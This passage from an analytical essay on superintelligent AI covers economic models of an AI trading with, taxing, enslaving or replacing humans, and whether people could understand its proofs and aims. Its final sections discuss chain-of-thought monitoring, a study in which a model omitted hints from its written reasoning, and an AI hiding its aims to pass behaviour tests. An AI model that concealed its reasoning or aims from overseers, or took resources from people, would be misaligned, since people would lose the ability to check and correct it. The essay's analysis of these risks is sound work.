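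An AI might want people to do things for it as well as believe things. People who doubt that it would offer anything in return often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us.

Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning inside pipes, chasing pests off crops, carrying glue into cracks, and checking buildings for smoke. We can't get this work by force, because killing ants and taking their crumbs doesn't get it done.

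Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so the colony would eat 2 kilograms, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day, and she guesses that less than 50 grams of crumbs fall on the cafeteria floor each day.

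That isn't much of a bargain. Grace estimates that human cleaning costs about $35 an hour, so $5 would pay for nearly nine minutes, and a fast sweeper might finish a small floor in that time. But she chose the cafeteria as an example of a job where ants have little advantage over us, and they would be better suited to cleaning the outside of a skyscraper.

One reader replied that ants could physically do most of the jobs on Grace's list, but that even with a shared language, a colony couldn't understand a new plan or organise itself to carry one out. Grace had partly conceded this, noting that an ant might not be able to remember a promise it made five minutes earlier. Humans can follow instructions and remember promises, so this reply doesn't rule out trade between an AI and us.

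We might not keep the promises. A different reader said he wouldn't make a deal with talking ants if he expected 1% of them to take the offer as an insult and devote themselves to chewing through his wiring. If 1% of people reacted that way to an AI that told them to leave their land, it would face 80 million saboteurs.

The more serious objection is that a superintelligence could build better workers. One commenter pointed out that even if ants could talk, keep bargains and do useful work, people wouldn't trade with them if a technology could do the same work with fewer resources. People might also breed ants that ate less and accepted a smaller share. Another commenter noted that people communicate with dogs well enough to train them, but don't bargain with them. A film studio might earn millions from Lassie and give her biscuits in return. People also bred wolves into dogs because wolves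 were difficult to live with.

Grace accepts that an AI will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, and that we would then be less useful to it than talking ants would be to us. She thinks we might keep some niche jobs for a while before then. She also describes a deal that would require no skill from the ants. If they could understand us, we could offer them a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, and both sides would be better off than if we poisoned them. An AI that wanted a city's land could offer the people living there a similar deal.

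Even if an AI had good reason to talk to people who were in its way, it might only threaten them. Readers discussed an analogy in which poisoning ants would cost $20 and the ants offered to leave for $1. In theory, both sides gain from the deal. But one reader pointed out that if the ants believe you will poison them, you can tell them to leave and pay nothing. Another thought most people would regard the ants' offer as extortion.

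### When would it pay instead of stealing?

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, tries to work out when a powerful AI would leave people with something. Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and cares nothing for human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, so it can buy the zinc or steal it.

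At first, people are strong enough to punish theft, but the AI will trade honestly only if they would actually carry out that threat. Suppose the AI would gain 5 points from buying the zinc and 8 from stealing it, but would lose 20 if people punished the theft. People would lose 10 points from the theft and 4 from punishing it. They would rather punish it than put up with the loss, so the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 points by punishing it, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would know this and steal.

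Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish. It can still take all the zinc or leave people enough to make more. If it takes everything, it receives a large amount, S, this year and only a small amount, s, in each later year. Production falls because people have fled to a rival AI or see no point in working. If it takes a share, it receives a middling amount, T, every year. The result depends on δ, the fraction of this year's value that the AI puts on the same gain a year later. It takes a share if:

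δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The left-hand side is what the AI would lose next year by stealing now, reduced because next year counts for less. The right-hand side is what it gives up now by holding back. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, it holds back if δ is at least two thirds. At δ = 0.9, taking a share every year is worth 400 today and taking everything is worth 190, so it holds back. At δ = 0.5, the figures are 80 and 110, so it takes everything.

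Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it doesn't grow old and can make backups of itself. He compares it to a "rational autocrat", who taxes people instead of ruining them. The AI would have to tell people what the tax was, and might even promise to limit it so that they would produce more. But nobody could enforce the promise, so people could rely on it only as long as the AI would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

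In Thompson's last case, the AI has one chance to take the zinc and no reason to protect future production. People respond by making only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. The AI can then get more zinc only by paying in advance. If buying zinc is worth 50 points to it and ignoring people is worth 20, it pays if it values later delivery at least 40% as much as immediate delivery. Thompson adapted this case from a model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

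This case assumes that the AI can steal zinc but won't force anyone to make it. An AI that nobody could punish might threaten to kill people who stopped working. Thompson does discuss slavery, arguing that a patient AI would feed, treat and educate its slaves if that made them more productive. Such an AI would need to give people orders, but not to get their consent.

The model depends on the AI wanting what humans produce. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make either a computer chip or a kilogram of zinc with the same effort, while a person can make only zinc, one kilogram a day. If the AI buys the zinc for half a chip, it saves the effort of making half a chip every day.

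This assumes the person will be there either way. If the land that feeds her could power machines that make five chips a day, the AI loses four and a half chips a day by trading with her. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes this objection using the example of horses, which people have sent to glue factories when the horses' work was worth less than their hay. In the essay, $77 represents the value of the sunlight Earth receives. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that people could produce more with that sunlight than a superintelligence could, and according to the essay, it would be odd if they did.

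We can extend Thompson's example to an AI that can replace people with machines. If it takes everything and puts machines on the land, it might receive 100 this year and 60 in every later year. Taxing people brings in only 40 a year, so replacing them is better for the AI however patient it is. A patient AI gains even more, because the extra 20 a year continues indefinitely. Thompson argues that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape, but an AI's patience no longer protects people once machines can replace them.

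Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI. He says it would have little reason to steal but might still harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then offer to pay it to stop, but they have nothing that a self-sufficient AI wants.

People might do better to negotiate earlier, while the AI still needs them. One of Grace's readers suggested trading our help for a promise of 0.000001% of the universe. This would give the AI an excellent reason to talk to people, but also to lie to them. The same reader noted that if people could tell whether an AI would keep such a promise, they could probably also build a safe AI.

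### Why might it fall silent?

An AI that no longer needed people might still talk to them for a while, as one does in Stanisław Lem's novel *Golem XIV* (1981). The American military builds a computer, Golem, to help it fight wars. As Golem becomes more intelligent, it finds the military's demands illogical and loses interest in them. It instead lectures people about itself and their place in evolution, then abruptly stops communicating.

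Golem talks to people out of curiosity, not because it needs their help. Lem said that purely intellectual curiosity was the only trait it shared with humans. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?*, Golem is sometimes courteous and sometimes ignores every attempt to talk to it. Even the greatest mathematical talent doesn't intrigue it, but people whose abilities cross several fields occasionally do. Lem.pl, the writer's official site, reproduces the book's instructions for visitors. Visitors must agree on a topic with Golem at least four weeks ahead and remember that it may behave as if it has a personality for reasons of its own.

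In Lem's book, Golem's conversations with people can't last because they hold back its development. Golem has paused that development because it would lose the ability to communicate with people if it became much more intelligent. Lem doesn't say why it finally stops talking, and nobody in the book's fictional afterword knows. Golem may have resumed its development, run out of questions, or decided that its listeners had learned all they could.

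Honest Annie, an older military computer in Lem's book, is far more intelligent than Golem and never speaks to people. Its silence may result from its greater intelligence, or the two machines may simply want different things. An AI with no curiosity about people would have no reason to start talking to them, however intelligent it was.

Lem's explanation is also less convincing for a real superintelligence, which wouldn't have to stop growing to talk. It could leave a smaller program behind to answer questions. Even if people couldn't follow the AI's thoughts, the program could still tell them, for example, that the AI was about to flood a particular valley. An AI that cared about people even slightly would have a reason to give that warning.

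## Could humans understand what it said?

A warning that a valley is about to flood is easy to understand. The engineering behind the flood might not be, and people might have no idea why the AI wanted a lake there. Someone who asks whether humans could understand a superintelligence might mean any of four things:

- decoding its language, or knowing what its sentences mean
- following its reasons, or seeing why its conclusions are true
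- checking its claims, or finding out whether they are true
- grasping its aims, or knowing what it is trying to achieve

The people in the valley could decode the warning and check it by watching the river, without understanding the AI's calculations or knowing what the lake was for.

An AI that had learned from human text could write in any major human language. Humans would have trouble decoding its messages only if it used a private code or if another civilisation had built it. They would find it harder to be confident about its reasons, claims and aims.

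### How can people check a proof they can't follow?

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize each. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians wanted a proof that the theory is consistent even without simplifying approximations.

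OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the AI's proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied. But they also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language.

The physicists could accept a proof they didn't understand because the AI had also written it in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In a Lean proof, every step has to follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a computer checks each step. The physicists only had to check that the code stated the right problem. The code is about a million lines long, so at ten seconds a line, someone working eight hours a day would need almost a year just to read it.

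Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In its standard library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, because the software requires every division to have an answer. A mathematician who forgets to exclude zero from a formula may produce a valid proof of the wrong claim.

Most of a superintelligence's claims would be harder to check than a theorem. People would have to run trials to find out whether a new drug was safe. If the AI promised to leave them alone for a thousand years, they would have to wait that long to confirm that it had kept its promise.

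### Would another mind share our concepts?

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought that people and aliens could converse if both sides wanted to. He gave two reasons to expect aliens to think as we do in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), although he called his arguments "very weak".

One reason humans might understand a superintelligent AI is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. Each needs the concept of a thing to manage space and materials, and the concept of a goal to manage time. Minsky expected aliens to use both concepts because the concepts are easy to evolve and seem to have no easily evolved alternatives.

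His other reason is that very simple ideas have few similar alternatives, which he called the sparseness principle. He and his student Daniel Bobrow once set out to explore every possible computer program, starting with the simplest, and found that the first few thousand showed only a handful of behaviours. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. A mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will therefore probably discover counting, and it will be the same counting as ours.

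Minsky asks readers to try inventing a slightly different arithmetic. If you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 and 2 make 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once you fix everything else to match, you have only renamed the old numbers. If you instead declare that 139 equals 145, then 6 equals 0 and 4 plus 5 equals 3, so you can no longer use the numbers to count sheep.

This is a good argument that we could discuss arithmetic with almost any intelligent being. The mathematician Hans Freudenthal had designed a language for radio messages to aliens, called Lincos, which starts with arithmetic and builds up to social ideas. Minsky thought it might work, but he accepted that sparseness has to fail at some point, because complicated ideas can vary in many ways. He also accepted that communication might be infeasible with aliens who had evolved so far beyond us that we couldn't make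 sense of their concerns, though they might still keep track of space and time in ways we recognised.

A superintelligence would be much like those aliens, except that an AI trained on human writing would begin with many of our concepts, even if other minds didn't tend to develop them. It could start from those concepts to explain a new idea, as a physics teacher uses water in pipes to explain electricity, but we might still understand little of the idea.

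In his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a language that nobody could ever translate into ours. Suppose a machine makes the same sound whenever it rains. We can guess that the sound means "rain" only if we assume that the machine is usually right about the weather. If it might be wrong about everything, the sound could mean anything. In his view, we therefore have to treat a speaker as mostly right about the world before we can interpret its speech, and by the time we have good evidence that it is speaking, we have already translated some of what it says.

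Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could talk to each other but would never understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism. If one of them adopted Davidson's argument, he might wrongly conclude that his people could express anything, and we might be making the same mistake. Davidson's argument makes it likely that we could translate a superintelligence's remarks about the rain, but Nagel's example suggests that this tells us little about whether we could understand its physics.

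### Are some explanations beyond any human?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks Nagel's example describes a threshold that we have already crossed. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He compares human minds to computers, since a laptop with enough time and memory can run any program that a supercomputer can. A superintelligence might think faster than us and remember more, but Deutsch thinks we could eventually grasp any explanation it had.

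The philosopher Colin McGinn reached the opposite conclusion in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey's mind is closed to the theory of electrons, and more time or memory wouldn't change that. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. If he is right, a differently built mind might have many other theories that we could never understand.

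Deutsch can reply that monkeys don't construct explanations at all, so the gap between monkeys and people doesn't show that there is another gap above us. However, his comparison with computers proves less than it seems to. The universality of computers means that a patient person with enough paper could work through every calculation inside a superintelligence by hand and arrive at its answer, but she wouldn't necessarily understand any of it. Deutsch's argument requires that people could also understand why the steps work.

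An example can't easily settle the dispute. Nobody can present an explanation and prove that no human will ever understand it, because someone might understand it later. Deutsch can't examine every explanation either.

Even if Deutsch is right, people can only read so much in a lifetime. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. If the shortest full explanation of some discovery had 10 billion words, reading it once would take almost four lifetimes. Four people could divide it up, but each would understand a quarter of it and have to trust the others about the rest.

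Limited memory is also a problem. We can write things down, but to understand an argument we have to keep enough of it in mind to see how the parts fit together. A reader who has forgotten chapter one by chapter 9,000 can look it up, but only if she realises she needs it.

Deutsch's best answer is that good explanations are often short. Physicists explain why a tyre is hard without tracking every molecule of air inside it, and a new concept can shrink a long argument to a few lines. People might also improve their memories and speed of thought, similar to what Moravec proposed, but that offers little to people who want to stay as they are. So in practice, an explanation that is too long could be as inaccessible to us as one our minds can't grasp.

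Roman Yampolskiy, one of the people who wrote to a future superintelligence in 2023, has argued that humans will not fully understand advanced AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that some of its decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and simple enough for people to understand. He also claims that no human could fully understand the completely accurate explanation if the AI gave it.

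Suppose an AI rejects a loan application. Its decision depends on billions of weights, and a complete explanation would include all of them. "Your income is too low" is much easier to understand, but it leaves out nearly everything that happened inside the AI.

Complete accuracy is a high standard, though. A woman can't list everything in her brain that led her to marry her husband, but her friends may still understand the decision quite well. The more serious problem is that a superintelligence could choose what to leave out. The people Moravec describes listening to baby-talk have no way to tell a fair simplification from one that hides something important.

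### Could two minds communicate with no shared language?

A message can be copied accurately and still be misunderstood. In *Universal Semantic Communication*, the computer scientist Sudan (2009) describes moving a presentation to a new laptop. Every bit arrived intact, but the slides looked wrong because the new machine interpreted the bits differently.

Sudan and Brendan Juba had already asked whether two strangers could overcome this problem without help. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007), an early version of *Universal Semantic Communication I* (2008), describes an imaginary alien named Alice who contacts a human named Bob. They have no language in common. Alice has unlimited computing power, while Bob is an ordinary computer user with limited time. Juba and Sudan objected that Freudenthal's language would work only if the listener was already rather like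 a human, so they wanted to assume as little as possible.

Juba and Sudan first had to decide what would count as success. If Alice uses "left" to mean right and "clockwise" to mean anticlockwise, she and Bob might have a conversation that makes sense to both of them and never discover the mistake. Juba and Sudan therefore ask only whether Bob gets what he wanted from the conversation. In their main example, he wants the answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him.

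Suppose Bob is looking at a large board in the middle of a game of Hex, in which players take turns filling empty cells, and wants to know whether the next player can force a win. He can proceed as follows:

1. He lists possible interpretations of Alice's language, starting with the shortest. Each is a small program that turns his questions into signals and her signals into answers.
2. He uses the first interpretation to ask his question and then a series of follow-up questions.
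3. If the answers pass his checks, he accepts the result.
4. If they don't, he moves on to the next interpretation.

Bob can't check the answer by playing out every possible game, because players could fill 100 empty cells in about 10^158 different orders. But computer scientists had discovered by the early 1990s that a weak questioner can test a powerful respondent by asking follow-up questions partly at random. If Alice's answer is false, she has to defend it with more false answers, which eventually lead to a claim simple enough for Bob to check himself. If a false answer survives one round of questions a third of the time, it will survive 20 independent rounds less than once in three billion attempts.

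The strategy works for every problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems, however long it takes, using an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Hex belongs to this class because a computer can search all 10^158 orders while storing only one at a time. Each order has at most 100 moves, and the computer can reuse the same memory for the next.

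For problems outside PSPACE, Juba and Sudan prove that the strategy can't work in general, because whatever method Bob uses, some Alice who could help somebody else would mislead him. Earlier researchers had found the same limit for a Bob who understands Alice perfectly but doesn't trust her. Bob therefore doesn't need to trust Alice or start with a shared language if he can check her answers, but if he can't, even a well-meaning Alice may be unable to help him.

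The drawback is how long it takes. Each extra bit in the correct interpretation doubles the number of interpretations of that length. If Bob could test a million per second, he would need the following times to try them all:

| Length of the correct interpretation | Interpretations of that length | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
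| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 quadrillion years |

A hundred bits is about the size of a 12-letter word in a text file. A program that translated a real language would be far longer. Juba and Sudan also show that no cleverer strategy can avoid this kind of slowdown in general, as long as PSPACE contains problems that no fast program can solve, as nearly all computer scientists believe it does.

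Bob can do better if he has some idea of what Alice is like. Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, respond to the criticism that their method is inefficient by studying strangers whose expectations are similar. Suppose Bob tries the most plausible interpretations first, and gives the correct one a probability of 1 in 1,000. At most 1,000 interpretations can be that plausible, since their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so he will find the correct one within 1,000 attempts, even if it is millions of bits long. Minsky's shared concepts could help Bob decide which interpretations to try first.

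All this assumes that Alice is helpful. By their definition, there must be some possible Bob whom she could help solve the problem, no matter what anyone had said to her before. This excludes an Alice who stays silent or replies at random. It also excludes one who always knows the answer but secretly tosses a coin before each reply and reverses her answer if the coin lands heads. A superintelligence with no wish to speak might behave in any of these ways.

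If Alice is helpful, Bob learns who wins the game of Hex, but he may not learn why, and he can't infer from her correct answer what else she wants from him.

### Can experts learn a machine's ideas?

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some of the world's best players could learn from it.

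AlphaZero can't explain its moves in words. It represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for concepts, which they represented as directions. If each list had only two numbers, one direction might be "the first number goes up while the second goes down". They used a mathematical method called convex optimisation to find directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from worse ones it had considered.

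This produced many candidate concepts, most of which could have been useless. The researchers kept a concept only if another AI player could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games. For each concept they kept, they chose chess puzzles in which it mattered.

Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some of the puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, having learned from examples alone, without any explanation.

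Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The players might also have improved partly because they got used to this kind of puzzle.

The researchers discarded every concept that another AI couldn't learn, which probably removed many that people couldn't have learned either. The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. World champions are also unusual students. Chess teachers might eventually pass the ideas on to weaker players, though something might get lost each time.

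On the other hand, AlphaZero did nothing to help people understand it. A superintelligence that wanted to be understood could choose better examples, notice where a student was confused and try another approach.

### Do mathematicians understand AI-written proofs?

Since the summer of 2026, mathematicians have had a chance to learn from AIs that are much better than most experts on at least some problems.

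The first large batch was fairly readable. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. According to Quartz (2026), it released a 249-page manuscript and Lean code with no steps left unproved. Scientific American reports that experts who studied the manuscript grew frustrated because two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The experts evidently understood the proofs well enough to recognise whose ideas were in them.

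On 6 October OpenAI published the next, much bigger batch, with 722 manuscripts about 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. They found complete Lean certificates for 42% of the release, which is consistent with the figure of about 300 formalised results in Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

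OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of an error in a plus or minus sign, and it corrected 14 others. According to an OpenAI representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company published about half the results without full verification. Experts can check a proof that has no Lean certificate only by following its argument, which many found difficult. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

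The quantity alone is a problem. An expert who needed a month to understand each manuscript would need 60 years to understand all 722. OpenAI says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which comes to around 46 days for all 372 results. Mathematicians could share the work, but the model could produce another batch before they finished.

A paper may not explain the proof that the computer checked, even if it comes with a Lean certificate. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution. OpenAI says its models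 may have found two different proofs. If so, someone who worked through the paper would have learned the reasoning behind a proof that nobody had verified.

A result can be useful before anyone understands it. One of the October proofs dealt with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the million-dollar problems. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that it spared him some technical difficulties in his research. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, quotes him as saying he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) adds that nobody has finished verifying it. If Kim builds on the result and it turns out to be wrong, his own work may be wrong too, and he will have had no way to see the problem himself.

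In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof in Lean. At the end of the month, Vedomosti reported that experts were still assessing the claim, though some Lean users were completely confident in it, while 72news.ru reported that researchers had already verified it. Alpöge said it is strange that answers now often come before explanations.

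Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Marcus du Sautoy is pleased, because AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he might otherwise have died without knowing the answer. Kim's supervisor, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, says it is important to know why a result is true as well as whether it is.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason to want explanations. He has no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas behind all 372 results, they could use them for all sorts of other things. He notes that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. An AI that had taken over would presumably do both itself, so it could use its discoveries without our understanding them.

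These complaints don't show that the proofs are beyond human understanding. A badly written paper can contain a simple idea, and OpenAI's model may have been trained much more to solve problems than to explain the solutions. A person edited the model's paper on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis to make it more readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on the major results and has promised better explanations in future.

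Other evidence suggests that the ideas are within human reach. Caraiani calls the Riemann proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, told Mint that ten Balabans could have finished the job by the 1990s. But we would recognise much less in the work of a superintelligence that had spent a thousand years building on its own results.

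People might learn to read such proofs more efficiently. Stan Letovsky, who wrote his doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a program, hopes that research on software can help, because a Lean proof is a kind of program. His *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) describes recording programmers as they thought aloud while maintaining software, and modelling how a reader recognises recurring motifs. A reader who recognises a motif can treat a hundred lines of code as one step. This only works for motifs she has seen before, so a proof made entirely of new ones would still be slow to read.

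### Could people tell what it wanted?

An AI's aims could be much easier to understand than its reasoning. People could understand that a paperclip maximiser aims to make paperclips, even if nobody could follow its plans for making them. The opposite is also possible. In AI 2027, the officials who talk to Agent-5 understand its advice but have no idea what it is really trying to do.

Some aims might not have a short description, because training an AI doesn't write a goal into it as a sentence. If a misaligned AI's preferences depended on a billion details of its weights, it could answer any question about what it preferred, but even an honest summary might be misleading. People could also learn what it wanted and still not understand why anyone would want it, as Minsky feared with very advanced aliens.

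Many current AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly in ordinary language, and developers can read it to look for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that this might not last, because new training methods could make the reasoning unreadable or remove the need to write it down.

Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That figure may not apply to newer Claude models, but the study shows that a model can write clear reasoning that omits part of what influenced its answer.

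Outsiders often can't read the strongest models' reasoning at all. With its October proofs, OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". A summary may be readable even if the reasoning behind it wasn't.

A superintelligence could write a similar summary of its aims for us, but we would have no equivalent of Lean to check that the summary was honest. We could test its behaviour, but an AI that was hiding its aims would try to pass the tests. We might have better luck with a narrower question, such as whether it is building something that would harm us, because we could answer that without a full account of what it values.
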